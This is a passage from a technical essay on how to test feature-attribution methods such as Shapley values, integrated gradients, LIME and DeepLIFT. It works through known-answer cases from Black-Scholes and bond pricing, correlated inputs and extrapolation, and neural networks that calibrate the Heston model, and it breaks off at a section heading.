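Chen and Gao then found a put for which integrated gradients broke monotonicity. It had a strike of 1,300, 0.3 years to maturity and a volatility of 0.40. The baseline had the index at 1,250, a strike of 1,240 and a volatility of 0.25. A put loses value when the index rises, so the index's attribution should have fallen steadily as the index rose from 1,220 to 1,320. It did so only with baseline Shapley. Chen and Gao blame the put's large gamma near the strike.

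Black-Scholes does not support that explanation. With the same inputs, integrated gradients on the formula gives the index an attribution of −21.4 at a level of 1,300 and −28.8 at 1,320, so the attribution moves in the required direction. At 1,300, the average slope along the integration path is −0.43 and shifting the path adds only +0.04, so gamma would have to be about ten times larger to violate the requirement. The failure probably comes from the pricing surface the network learned.

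The network's design makes this plausible. Its units use the ReLU function, which returns zero for negative values and leaves positive values unchanged, so the price surface consists of flat pieces joined at kinks. Delta jumps at each kink, but Chen and Gao's theorems assume a smooth function. Feng and colleagues saw ReLU networks create smaller discrepancies. They trained networks on 10,000 rows generated from a sum of separate functions of each input. The two methods should agree for such a sum, but they gave slightly different attributions on the trained networks.

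Black-Scholes can break monotonicity in other cases. Chen and Gao conclude that integrated gradients is safe for the stock price in a call, because a call's price rises with increasing slope. But their proof assumes that the stock is above its baseline. If it is below, xᵢ − bᵢ is negative and the shift works against the average slope. Take a one-year call with a strike of 100 and an interest rate of zero, a baseline with the stock at 100 and volatility at 0.10, and an explained volatility of 0.40:

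| | Stock at 60 | Stock at 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Call price | 1.46 | 0.09 |
| Stock's attribution, integrated gradients | −10.02 | −8.51 |
| Stock's attribution, baseline Shapley | −9.19 | −9.87 |

Integrated gradients attributes less to the stock after the larger fall. In a market panic, stocks often fall while volatility rises, so this case matters more in practice than that of a bond with no face value.

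### Passing with the wrong sizes

The requirements are all inequalities, so attributions can satisfy them and still be far from correct. If a method's attributions satisfy them, doubling every attribution gives a set that does too. Requiring the attributions to add up to the change in price would rule out the doubled set, but would still allow a wide range of values.

For the bond at 6%, a rule that always changes the rate first gives the rate an attribution of zero, and a rule that always changes it last gives it −83.5. Both rules satisfy all four requirements, and both produce attributions that add up to the price. The same is true of any weighted average of the two, so any attribution to the rate from 0 to −83.5 would pass.

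Testers also learn little when a method that provably satisfies the requirements passes. If a tester computes baseline Shapley exactly on a network whose price always rises with volatility, the sign is certain to be right. A wrong sign would mean that the software has a bug or that the network's price does not always rise with volatility. With sampled Shapley values, sampling error could also cause a wrong sign. The check is therefore more useful for finding problems in software and networks than for choosing between methods.

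Baseline Shapley can miss serious problems in a network. Chen trained a small network to predict default on a public credit dataset and examined an applicant with five late payments. Adding another payment that was 30 to 59 days late lowered the predicted probability of default by 0.015, when it should not have lowered it at all. Baseline Shapley still gave that input a larger positive attribution than before, because it averages over many combinations of inputs and the fault did not appear in most of them. The attribution from integrated gradients fell, which hinted at the problem, but it can also fall when a model is sound. Comparing the two predictions directly was the only reliable check.

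Chen and Guo (2026), in *Shapley in Context*, make a more ambitious case for the requirements. They adapt them to language models that process financial text, and argue that a method that behaves as expected in well-understood conditions deserves more trust in complicated ones. In one example, they explain the sentiment score that FinBERT, a language model trained on financial text, gives a sentence about a company's earnings. "Strong" gets an attribution of 0.95, and "stable" gets 0.57 when it replaces "strong", as expected. Baseline Shapley must produce this order whenever the model scores "strong" at least as high as "stable" in every version of the sentence. The example shows that the model treats the words sensibly, but it provides no evidence that 0.95 and 0.57 are the right sizes.

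### Requirements that ask too much

A failed check can also mean that the requirement was wrong. Chen and Gao list the second derivative of an option's price with respect to volatility as positive for calls and puts. In Black-Scholes, it is positive only when d₁ and d₂ have the same sign. For a one-year call with the stock and strike at 100 and an interest rate of zero, d₁ and d₂ have opposite signs, so the second derivative is negative. Raising volatility from 0.10 to 0.20 increases the price by 39.78 per unit of volatility, while raising it from 0.10 to 0.40 increases the price by 39.55 per unit. A tester who required the attribution per unit to rise would therefore reject a correct method.

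A similar mistake with the ordering requirement is to assume that a longer bond is always more sensitive to interest rates. In money terms, a 30-year zero-coupon bond is more sensitive than a ten-year one with the same face value only when the rate is below about 5.5%. If the rate rises from 6% to 10%, a 30-year bond with a face value of 100 loses 11.55 and a ten-year one loses 18.09. The 30-year bond loses a larger percentage of its value, but its starting price is much lower.

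Requirements can also conflict. Chen considers late payments of two lengths, where one more long delay always raises the risk of default by more than one more short delay. It seems reasonable to require that long delays also get the larger attribution per payment. In one example, the score is ln(1 + 10x₁ + 9x₂), where x₁ counts long delays and x₂ short ones. For an applicant with four long delays and one short one, compared with a baseline of none, the attributions per payment are:

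| | Long delay | Short delay |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Baseline Shapley | 0.67 | 1.25 |

Baseline Shapley fails the requirement about delays and integrated gradients passes, the reverse of the result for monotonicity. No method can meet both requirements along with the usual conditions for a fair division, because the theorem from Sundararajan and Najmi described earlier shows that only baseline Shapley satisfies monotonicity and those conditions. A tester who insists on monotonicity has therefore almost committed to baseline Shapley before running the test.

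Market data may not show the sign that theory predicts. Bakshi, Cao and Chen (2000), in *Do Call Prices and the Underlying Stock Always Move in the Same Direction?*, found that S&P 500 call prices often fell while the index rose, even after they allowed for the passage of time and trading frictions. The theoretical sign still holds when all other inputs stay fixed, but a network trained on market prices may lack an input that moved at the same time, and so learn the opposite sign. An attribution with the "wrong" sign would then describe the network correctly. Before blaming the method, the tester should check the sign in the network's own prices. This check is quick with five inputs, because baseline Shapley compares only 16 pairs of prices for each input.

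A requirement that makes sense for prices may not make sense for risk. In *Explaining Risks*, Chen (2025) divides the standard deviation of a price, rather than the price itself, among the inputs. The sign of a derivative then no longer determines the sign of the attribution, because owning a stock and betting against it are equally risky by this measure. We also can't require an input that has the same effect on two models to get the same attribution in both. Suppose two assets each have a standard deviation of 10 and their returns are uncorrelated. Each asset held alone gets an attribution of 10, but a portfolio of both has a standard deviation of 14.1, so their attributions must add up to 14.1 and can't both be 10.

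Chen applies this approach to the Black-Scholes formula, for a one-month call on the S&P 500 at the end of 2008 with a strike of 800 and the index near 890. Pricing this call under the market conditions of each day in 2008 gives prices with a standard deviation of 19.6. The Shapley value attributes 13.8 of this to the index, 5.7 to volatility and 0.1 to the interest rate. Chen says this order matches expectations, but many other ways of dividing the 19.6 would give the same order. The sizes of the attributions are easier to check here than for a network trained on market prices, because anyone with the same data can recompute them from the formula.

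## When the inputs move together

Testing an attribution method on independent inputs can make it look better than it is. With independent inputs, Baseline Shapley's mixed points resemble the training data. The tester also doesn't have to decide what an absent input means, because the two main answers agree. Sarpong and Commey note that they agree only when the inputs are independent. In real data, volatility tends to rise when stocks fall, and people with larger loans make larger monthly repayments. A method that did well on independent inputs may do much worse on such data.

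### A test from the Bank of England

In *Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 post on the Bank of England's staff blog Bank Underground, Cickovic and Serafino measured how much worse feature attributions get when inputs are correlated. They generated data sets of 50,000 rows and 50 inputs, in which the outcome was a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise. The inputs were independent in one version and correlated in the other, mostly weakly, with a median absolute correlation of about 0.20.

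They fitted four models to each version: a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient boosting model (an ensemble of trees built one after another) and a neural network. They then applied SHAP, LIME, permutation importance and partial dependence plots, which show how the average prediction changes as one input varies. They repeated this 500 times and compared each method's ranking of the top ten inputs with the ranking of the true weights.

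The rank correlations were close to 1 when the inputs were independent. With correlated inputs, the medians typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs had negative values. In many runs, inputs from the true top three fell far down the ranking or out of the top ten, while inputs with little or no weight moved up.

Cickovic and Serafino conclude that these methods become unreliable under even modest correlation. Their results show that a benchmark with independent inputs can greatly overstate how reliable the methods are. But they compare attributions on trained models with the weights in the formula, so they cannot separate the method's error from the model's. For a linear regression, correlation alone should not change SHAP's usual ranking, because each attribution is still the coefficient times the input's distance from its mean. A low score would point to badly estimated coefficients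 or to inputs with unequal spreads.

### Two ways to replace an absent input

The interventional version of the Shapley value is the one that Kernel SHAP estimates from background data. It draws the absent inputs without regard to the inputs that are present:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

The conditional version draws them from cases that match the inputs that are present:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

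Here E means the average, x_S the explained values of the inputs in S, and X_rest the randomly drawn values of the others.

Suppose the output is simply x₁, and x₂ is a decoy. Both are standard normal, their correlation is 0.8, and both equal 1 at the explained point. Among cases where x₂ is 1, the average of x₁ is 0.8, so the two versions differ when only the decoy is present:

| Inputs present | Interventional | Conditional |
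|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

In the interventional version, x₁ adds 1 in either order and the decoy adds nothing, so the attributions are 1 and 0. In the conditional version, x₁ adds 1 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second, so its attribution is the average, 0.6. The decoy adds 0.8 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its attribution is 0.4.

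Correlation also makes it easier for a network to learn the wrong input. A network that computes 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ has a typical error of 0.14 when the inputs are independent but only 0.06 when their correlation is 0.8, so training does less to correct it. Its interventional values at the explained point are 0.9 and 0.1, which match its coefficients exactly. Its conditional values are 0.58 and 0.42, close to the formula's. Conditional values are therefore a poor way to detect that a network has learned to use a decoy.

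### True to the model or true to the data

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* calls the disagreement over such decoys the "indirect influence" debate. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the interventional answer. They distinguish an applicant's real characteristics from the numbers typed into the model. However the real characteristics affect one another, the typed numbers cause the output, so the way to measure an input's effect is to change its number and hold the others fixed. Changing a number the model doesn't use has no effect on the output, so that input's attribution should be zero.

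Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, defend the conditional answer. They object mainly that interventional values depend on the model's output for unrealistic combinations of inputs, where training has not controlled it. They also show that interventional values can fail to reveal a model's reliance on a sensitive input. They trained a network to predict whether a person earns over $50,000, then adjusted it to stop depending on sex. The adjusted network made the same predictions on 98.5% of the data, but its interventional value for sex was zero. The conditional values for the two networks were similar.

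A defender of interventional values can reply that zero is correct because the adjusted network no longer uses sex. The network may still treat men and women differently through other inputs, but comparing its decisions for the two groups would show that more directly than an attribution would.

Frye and colleagues also ran a test with a known answer. They generated 10,000 points with 20 inputs each and made 1% of them outliers, whose first five inputs broke the pattern in the rest of the data. A model identified every outlier correctly. Interventional values failed to rank those five inputs highest for a quarter of the outliers with very little noise, and for two-thirds with the most noise. Conditional values failed far less often. However, the known answer is about how the outliers differ from the other data, not how the model works, so the test does not show that interventional values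 described the model incorrectly.

The same problem affects two tests on linear formulas that reached opposite conclusions. In each, the method that did better was the one designed to estimate the values the test took as the truth. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, used the conditional values. With three normally distributed inputs, standard Kernel SHAP, which computes interventional values, did worse than all their conditional methods once the correlation exceeded 0.05. Janzing and colleagues used each coefficient times the input's distance from its mean, which is the interventional value for a linear formula, and found that Kernel SHAP had smaller errors than the software from Aas and colleagues.

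*True to the Model or True to the Data?* gives two examples to support its view that the choice depends on the purpose. In the first, the researchers took a model of loan default and reset each applicant's inputs to their averages, starting with the input that had the largest attribution. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking. This result is almost guaranteed for a linear score, because an input's interventional value equals the change in the score when that input is reset.

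In the second example, 40 of 1,000 genes determined a simulated response to a drug. The model was a lasso, a regression that tends to keep one of several correlated inputs and drop the rest. Conditional values found more of the 40 genes because they gave credit to the dropped ones. But interventional values did about as well with a regression that spreads its weights over correlated inputs. Fitting that model took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours.

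A third position is that the answer depends on why the inputs are correlated. In *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), an absent input responds to a present one only if the present one influences it. The decoy therefore gets 0 if it and x₁ share a cause, and 0.4 if it causes x₁. *RelShap* (2026) covers inputs that other inputs determine completely, as a loan's amount determines its repayment when the rate and term are fixed. In its linear example, half of the derived input's interventional value moves to the input that determines it. Black-Scholes cannot supply this causal information because the formula does not explain why volatility rises when stocks fall.

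*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) combines the two values by separating the part due to the model from the part due to dependence between the inputs. A report would then show both the 0 and the 0.4 for the decoy.

### Choosing an answer key

Interventional values are the better answer key for testing whether a method describes a network, because they give zero to any input the network ignores. Conditional values suit someone who wants to know which inputs carry information about the outcome, such as a lender deciding which data to buy.

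The answer key also has to use the same kind of value that the software estimates. The shapr package from Aas and colleagues estimates conditional values, so it passes the test if it assigns 0.4 to the decoy.

Conditional values are hard to compute on real data because the conditional distributions are unknown. Averaging over rows that match exactly does not work for continuous inputs such as prices. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if no other row shares any of the explained row's values, every input gets the same attribution, regardless of the model. Aas and colleagues instead fit a distribution to the data or give more weight to similar rows. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) estimates the values with networks already trained on many other tables. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), two leading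 packages provide no confidence intervals with established reliability for conditional importance across a data set.

In a simulation, the tester chose the distribution and therefore knows it. If two inputs are jointly normal, the average of the first given the second is

μ₁ + ρ · (s₁/s₂) · (x₂ − μ₂)

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the means, s₁ and s₂ the standard deviations and ρ the correlation. This average is enough for a linear formula. For Black-Scholes, the tester has to draw many values from the conditional distribution, price the option at each one and average the prices.

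### The crash of 2008

Chen and Gao's fifth requirement is that an attribution use the model only inside its training region. This requirement applies when the region contains the baseline, the explained point and the straight line between any two of its points.

Chen and Gao use the financial crisis as their example. On 1 August 2008, the S&P 500 index was near 1,270 and volatility was about 0.23. On 21 November, the index was at 756 and volatility was at 0.81. To compare the two dates, baseline Shapley needs the network's price for a high index with high volatility and for a low index with low volatility, but the market data contained neither combination. Integrated gradients follows a line between the two dates that passes near some of the data. They therefore advise against using baseline Shapley in such periods.

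A formula can price the missing combinations. For a put with a strike of 1,000, one year to maturity and an interest rate of zero, Black-Scholes gives:

| | Volatility 0.23 | Volatility 0.81 |
|---|---|---|
| Index at 1,270 | 19.9 | 236.5 |
| Index at 756 | 254.8 | 413.5 |

The put gained 393.5 between the two dates. Baseline Shapley attributes 205.9 of this to the index and 187.6 to volatility. The gap of 18.3 is the difference between the prices at the two mixed points, 254.8 and 236.5. If a network priced the put exactly on both dates but overpriced it by 20 at the mixed point with the high index and high volatility, baseline Shapley would attribute more of the gain to volatility than to the index.

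Integrated gradients also reverses the ranking, even when applied to the formula itself, attributing 184.9 to the index and 208.6 to volatility. Switching to integrated gradients therefore avoids the mixed points but measures something different.

Staying on the line does not guarantee an accurate attribution either. Integrated gradients needs the effect of moving the index while volatility stays fixed, and the data contain few such moves. Consider a network whose price equals the formula's plus

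50 · [(σ − 0.23) − 0.58 · (1,270 − S)/514]

The bracket is zero everywhere on the line between the two dates, so the network's prices there are exact. At the mixed points they are wrong by 29, too high at one and too low at the other:

| | Index | Volatility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula, baseline Shapley | 205.9 | 187.6 | 393.5 |
| Network, baseline Shapley | 176.9 | 216.6 | 393.5 |
| Formula, integrated gradients | 184.9 | 208.6 | 393.5 |
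| Network, integrated gradients | 155.9 | 237.6 | 393.5 |

Both methods wrongly move 29 from the index to volatility. A check of the network's prices could easily miss this fault. If every row had a volatility within 0.05 of the line, no price would be off by more than 2.5, which is less than the typical test error of 3.85 for Chen and Gao's own put network. Integrated gradients avoids this problem only if the data spread widely enough around the line to determine each derivative.

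### Measuring the damage from extrapolation

Because a formula gives the right price at a mixed point, a tester can measure how badly a network extrapolates there.

Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, ran a test of this kind on permutation importance, which also creates mixed points because it shuffles one input at a time. Their formula was a weighted sum of ten inputs, each between 0 and 1. The first five inputs had a weight of 1 and the ninth had a weight of 1.2. The first two had a correlation of 0.9 and the rest were independent. On 2,000 rows, linear models ranked the inputs correctly, but random forests and neural networks ranked the first two above the third, fourth and fifth, and often above the ninth.

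A simpler formula showed why. The output depended only on x₁, but a random forest's predictions outside the training data also varied with x₂, because the nearest training rows differed in both inputs. More training data reduced the problem.

Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) repeated the ten-input test in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*. With free shuffling, the exact importance of the first input is 0.167 at any correlation. If the shuffling preserves a correlation of 0.9, the exact importance is 0.033. Their neural network extrapolated well, giving values close to 0.167 under free shuffling. These values differ from 0.033 only because the two kinds of shuffling define importance differently, but the paper counts the difference as an error because it takes 0.033 as the true value. The random forest's values rose above 0.167, which is an extrapolation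 error.

Extrapolation can badly distort attributions. Borgonovo and colleagues also modeled house values, which averaged 22.5, using a regression that included products of inputs. The regression explained about 92% of the variance in new data. But for a house with a predicted value of 6.0, SHAP gave the property-tax input an attribution of 448, because the calculation used absurd predictions such as −1,000 for mixed versions of the house. Extrapolation did little harm to the attributions for a neural network and a random forest on the same data, so a tester has to measure its effect for each model.

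For Black-Scholes, the test could go as follows:

1. Draw index levels and volatilities with a correlation of −0.9, and draw the strike, maturity and interest rate independently.
2. Copy the data and shuffle the volatility column in the copy. Every input keeps the same values, but the dependence disappears.
3. Price both data sets with the formula and train the same network design on each, with the same set of seeds.
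4. Check each network's prices on new rows drawn in the same way as its training data, and continue only if both networks are accurate.
5. Pick pairs of points from the correlated data as baselines and explained points. Give both points in a pair the same strike, maturity and interest rate, so that there are only two mixed points.
6. Subtract the formula's price from each network's price at all four points.
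7. Compute exact baseline Shapley and integrated gradients on the formula and on both networks.
8. Repeat with weaker correlations and with more rows.

If the network trained on correlated data is accurate at the two original points but not at the mixed ones, extrapolation is the problem. The network trained on shuffled data differs only in how its training data paired the index with volatility, so the difference in attribution error between the two networks measures the effect of dependence. The tester can then run sampled Kernel SHAP on both networks and compare the results with each network's exact Shapley values. If the sampling error is about the same on both, the dependence has harmed the network and not the method.

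When the damage is large, one remedy is to group the inputs that move together, as Cickovic and Serafino suggest. In the crash example, the index and volatility would jointly get 393.5. A trader can calculate that figure from only the prices on the two actual dates, but can't use it to determine how much of the gain came from the fall in the index.

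## Testing attribution on a network that calibrates the Heston model

Calibration networks, which estimate a model's parameters from implied volatilities, are harder to test than pricing networks because there are no readily available correct attributions to compare against. Damiano Brigo, Xiaoshan Huang, Andrea Pallavicini and Haitz Sáez de Ocáriz Borde studied this case in *Interpretability in deep learning for finance*, which they posted in 2021 and published in Risk Sciences in 2026. They concluded that "global" Shapley values explained their networks well and that "local" methods such as LIME did not, but the evidence supports only part of that conclusion.

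### The Heston model

Steven Heston's 1993 model describes a stock price S and its variance v with two equations:

dS = r·S·dt + √v·S·dW₁

dv = κ(θ − v)·dt + ξ·√v·dW₂

Here dt is a short interval of time, r is the interest rate, and dW₁ and dW₂ are random shocks. The five parameters to calibrate are today's variance v₀, the long-run variance θ (theta), the speed κ (kappa) at which the variance reverts to θ, the volatility of the variance ξ (xi), and the correlation ρ (rho) between the two shocks.

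Janek, Kluge and colleagues (2010), in *FX smile in the Heston model*, give the option price. For a call on a stock without dividends, it has the same form as Black-Scholes:

C = S·P₁ − K·exp(−rT)·P₂

P₁ and P₂ take the place of N(d₁) and N(d₂), and each contains an integral:

Pⱼ = ½ + (1/π) · ∫₀^∞ Re[exp(−iu·ln K) · fⱼ(u) / (iu)] du

Here, i is the square root of −1, Re means the real part, and fⱼ is a known function of the five parameters that encodes the distribution of the future stock price.

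The parameters affect different parts of the implied volatility surface. The overall level depends mainly on the average variance that the model expects up to maturity:

w·v₀ + (1 − w)·θ, where w = [1 − exp(−κT)] / (κT)

If κ is 5, today's variance, v₀, has a weight of 0.79 at a maturity of 0.1 years but only 0.10 at two years. Short-maturity options should therefore be more informative about v₀, and long-maturity options about θ. *Volatility Surface Reconstruction using Deep Learning under No-Arbitrage Constraints* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that the implied volatility of at-the-money options, whose strike equals the stock price, is close to √v₀ at short maturities and approaches √θ at long ones.

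The speed κ determines how quickly the weight shifts from v₀ to θ. A small change in κ moves the average variance most at a maturity of about 1.79/κ, or 0.36 years when κ is 5. If v₀ and θ are equal, κ has no effect on the average variance.

The last two parameters, ξ and ρ, determine how implied volatility varies with the strike. A plot of implied volatility against strike often curves upwards at both ends and is known as a smile. A higher ξ makes the smile more curved, while ρ tilts it. For options close to the money and close to expiry, the slope of the squared implied volatility with respect to ln(K/S) is ρξ/2, a standard result that *Diamonds and forward variance models* (2022) recovers as a special case. A correlation of −0.5 with a ξ of 0.4 gives a slope of −0.1, and so does a correlation of −0.25 with a ξ of 0.8. To separate the two parameters, a network needs the smile's curvature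 as well as this slope.

### The data and the two networks

Each surface had 88 points, one for each combination of 11 strikes and eight maturities. The strikes ran from 50% to 150% of the stock price in steps of ten percentage points, and the maturities were 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, 1.2, 1.5, 1.8 and 2.0 years. Brigo and colleagues simulated 10,000 surfaces and used 8,500 for training and 1,500 for testing.

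The study grew out of a master's thesis, which gives more detail about the design. Huang (2020), in *Interpretability in Deep Learning for Heston Smile Modeling Calibration*, drew each parameter uniformly from a range:

| Parameter | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| v₀ | 0.0001 | 0.04 |
| θ | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| κ | 1 | 10 |
| ξ | 0.01 | 1 |
| ρ | −0.95 | −0.10 |

Huang kept only the parameter sets that met the Feller condition, 2κθ > ξ², which about one random draw in six would fail. This makes the data less realistic, because Janek and colleagues point out that calibrations to market prices often break the condition. Nothing in the networks enforced it, and about four of the 1,500 parameter sets that the first network returned for the test surfaces broke it.

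The first network was fully connected, so every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. It had three hidden layers of 67, 46 and 25 units and 10,396 weights in total. The second was a convolutional network, a type common in image recognition, with 19,825 weights. It treated the surface as an image of 8 by 11 pixels, passed 32 small filters over it, and kept only the largest value in each two-by-two block of the result.

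Huang standardised the convolutional network's inputs. For the fully connected network, Huang added a whitening step, which replaces the 88 volatilities with 88 mixtures of them meant to be uncorrelated. Some of the mixtures remained correlated, and whitening did not make either network more accurate. Roeder and Dimitroff, whose design inspired the fully connected network, had the same trouble with whitening on Heston data in *Volatility model calibration with neural networks* (2020), although it worked on their other four data sets.

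The fully connected network was much more accurate, especially for ρ, ξ and κ. *Interpretability in deep learning for finance* suggests that the filters and the block-by-block selection discarded information. Losing some detail matters less in image classification than in calibration, where the network has to return exact numbers.

Both networks made a few large errors, which Brigo and colleagues attribute to surfaces that look nearly the same despite having different parameters. The slope formula shows how this can happen. When ξ is 0.01, changing ρ from −0.95 to −0.10 changes the slope only from −0.005 to −0.0005, so ρ is very hard to infer from the surface.

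### DeepLIFT and LRP

Besides LIME and SHAP, the study used two methods that work through a network from the output back to the inputs. DeepLIFT compares each unit's value with its value at a baseline. It divides the change in a unit's output among the unit's inputs, in proportion to how much each input contributed to the change in the unit's weighted sum, and repeats this layer by layer. The final attributions add up to the difference between the explained output and the baseline output.

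Suppose a unit computes 2x₁ + 3x₂ − 2 and returns zero if the result is negative. It returns 0 at the baseline, where both inputs are 0, and 3 when both inputs are 1. The weighted sum rises by 5 from the baseline, 2 from x₁ and 3 from x₂, so DeepLIFT attributes two-fifths of the output, or 1.2, to x₁ and the other 1.8 to x₂.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes back the output itself instead of a change from a baseline. In the standard version, which Huang used, each input gets the output multiplied by its share of a weighted sum that includes the constant. Here x₁ gets 2, x₂ gets 3, and the remaining −2 goes to the constant. The two methods agree when there are no constants and every unit returns zero for an input of zero.

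### What the methods found

For LIME, DeepLIFT and LRP, the study averaged the absolute attributions over the 1,500 test surfaces and displayed them as heat maps, with one cell for each combination of strike and maturity. These maps covered the output as a whole, with all five parameters taken together. Huang describes the main patterns, and the last row gives the equivalent result for SHAP:

| Method | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
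|---|---|---|
| LIME | Scattered | Scattered |
| DeepLIFT | 0.1 and 0.3 years, with strikes of 60% and 150% at the top | Both wings, up to 1.2 years |
| LRP | Short maturities, both wings | Short maturities, high strikes |
| SHAP | Mostly 0.1 and 0.3 years, both at the money and in the wings | Mostly 0.1 and 0.3 years, near the money |

LIME's results also changed from run to run. For one test surface, the fully connected network estimated κ at 6.47, and the inputs LIME ranked highest were mostly long maturities. Huang warns that a second run on the same surface would probably give completely different attributions.

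Only SHAP had separate results for each parameter. These are the two top-ranked inputs in Huang's thesis, with the strike as a percentage of the stock price:

| Parameter | Where Huang expected the information | Fully connected | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₀ | Short maturities, at the money | 90% and 110%, 0.1 years | 100% and 90%, 0.1 years |
| θ | Long maturities | 50%, 1.5 and 1.8 years | 120% and 110%, 1.5 years |
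| κ | Wings | 70% and 80%, 0.3 years | 50%, 0.6 years; 80%, 0.3 years |
| ξ | Wings | 50%, 0.3 years; 150%, 0.1 years | 100%, 0.1 years (top input only) |
| ρ | Wings | 150% and 70%, 0.1 years | 140% and 90%, 0.1 years |

The results for v₀, θ and ρ broadly match the expectations on both networks, but those for ξ match only on the fully connected one. Brigo and colleagues also repeated the work with a larger data set. This can show whether the results depend on a small sample, but it can't fix problems in how the study compared the methods.

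### Every method in the comparison was local

A SHAP value explains one output for one surface, just as a DeepLIFT attribution does. *Interpretability in deep learning for finance* made SHAP and the other methods global in the same way, by averaging absolute values over the test surfaces. In the publisher's announcement of the paper, however, Brigo says that local methods "often produced unstable or financially unintuitive explanations", while global methods based on Shapley values matched the model's known behaviour. Afzali and colleagues, who studied Heston calibration in 2026, describe their SHAP values as local explanations that they then aggregate.

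The study's version of SHAP was also closely related to DeepLIFT, one of the methods it was supposed to outperform. Huang used Deep SHAP, which estimates Shapley values by passing DeepLIFT's multipliers back through the network. The two methods differ mainly in their baselines. DeepLIFT used an array of zeros, while Deep SHAP measures contributions from the average output over background data. An input of zero stands for an average value once the data have been centred, so DeepLIFT compared each surface with roughly one average surface, while Deep SHAP compared it with many real ones. The two methods can give different results for a curved function, but it would be surprising if one were sound and the other useless.

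*Deep Learning Interpretability for Rough Volatility* (Yuan, Brigo and colleagues, 2024) re-examined the Heston results for the fully connected network and found that DeepLIFT and LRP agreed with SHAP on the importance of short maturities, and that LIME was the only method that did not.

Huang had tried four more methods on the same network: the absolute raw gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, and occlusion, which sets one input to zero and records the change in output. All four also ranked maturities of 0.1 and 0.3 years highest. Seven of the eight methods therefore agree about maturity, including six that the study would class as local or that work one surface at a time.

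The tests also differed in how informative they were. SHAP had a separate map for each parameter, so its results could be compared with expectations about v₀ or ρ. DeepLIFT had a single map for all five parameters, which can't show whether it would have linked θ to long maturities. A single map also depends on the parameters' units. κ varies over a range of 9 and v₀ over a range of only 0.04, so without rescaling, the map would mostly describe κ. Huang listed separate maps for the other methods as future work.

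### Why LIME's maps looked random

Brigo and colleagues took LIME's scattered maps as a sign that the relationship between surfaces and parameters is highly nonlinear. Sampling noise is a simpler explanation for at least part of the scatter. When LIME's attributions differ between runs on the same network and surface, only its random sample of perturbed inputs has changed.

Averaging over 1,500 surfaces does not remove this noise, because the study averaged absolute values. Suppose the noise in each coefficient is normal with a standard deviation of 1. An input whose true coefficient is always zero then has an average absolute coefficient of 0.80. An input whose true coefficient is 0.5 averages 0.90, which is only slightly higher, and using more surfaces does not widen the gap.

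A tester could check this by increasing the number of perturbed points until two runs agree. If the map then showed a clear pattern, the problem would be LIME's settings, but if it stayed scattered, the nonlinear explanation would be more convincing. Either way, a tester can see without any theory about the Heston model that LIME, as the study used it, was too unstable to explain a single calibration.

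### Whitening blurs the heat maps

Whitening mixed the 88 implied volatilities together before they reached the fully connected network, but the heat maps label each mixed input with a single strike and maturity. Afzali and colleagues used the same kind of whitening and warn readers not to interpret their own maps contract by contract.

The effect can be large. Take two standardised volatilities, x₁ and x₂, with a correlation of 0.9. Whitening turns them into

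z₁ = 1.94x₁ − 1.22x₂

z₂ = 1.94x₂ − 1.22x₁

Solving for the first volatility gives x₁ = 0.85z₁ + 0.53z₂. If z₁ and z₂ have similar distributions, a network that uses only x₁ will have average attributions to them in the ratio 0.85 to 0.53. On the heat map, the second option would get 39% of the credit although the network doesn't use it. With a correlation of 0.99, it would get 46%. Neighbouring points on a volatility surface are often correlated this strongly.

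This type of whitening keeps each mixture as close as possible to the original volatility, so the maps are probably still a rough guide to regions of the surface, but they can't support a claim about a particular option. This is easy to fix by treating the scaling and whitening as the network's first layer and computing the attributions for the original volatilities, which leaves the network's output unchanged.

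The convolutional network had no whitening, so its maps refer to actual points on the surface. But the two networks' maps therefore measure different things, and a difference between them may come from the whitening instead of the networks.

### Expectations that fit more than one result

The study judged the methods by comparing their results with specialists' expectations, without computing the correct attributions. This works reasonably well for v₀ and θ, where the average-variance formula gives a clear prediction. For other parameters, the expectations are loose enough to fit several different results.

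Huang expected the wings to matter for κ because the variance should revert faster when it is at an extreme. Afzali and colleagues expected κ to act mainly at longer maturities. Janek and colleagues found that changing κ affects the smile more at the money than in the wings, and that a change in ξ can often offset it. A map could therefore highlight almost any region and match one of these three accounts.

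The formula for average variance gives a more specific prediction. Since κ ranged from 1 to 10, the maturity where κ matters most ranged from 1.8 years down to 0.18, and was 0.33 years for the middle value of 5.5. SHAP's top inputs for κ had maturities of 0.3 years on the fully connected network and 0.3 and 0.6 years on the convolutional one. This supports SHAP better than the argument about wings does, though it covers only maturities, not strikes.

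Huang expected the wings to dominate the convolutional network's map for ξ because ξ controls the smile's curvature, but SHAP's top input was at the money. This is weaker evidence against the map than it looks. The simplest measure of curvature adds the volatilities at one strike on each side of the money and subtracts twice the at-the-money volatility, so a network that computed it would give the at-the-money volatility the largest weight in magnitude.

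Huang also argued that at-the-money volatility should matter most overall because at-the-money options trade most, and chose SHAP as the benchmark partly because it captured this best. Heavy trading makes a market price more trustworthy, so a bank has good reason to give it extra weight. But simulated volatilities are equally exact at every strike, and the networks were given no information about trading, so a method that ranked the wings as most important could have been right about these networks.

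Expectations are also hard to apply consistently. For v₀, Huang placed SHAP's top inputs near the money, while Yuan and colleagues summarised the Heston result as short maturities and the wings of the volatility smile.

### Judging the network by SHAP and SHAP by the network

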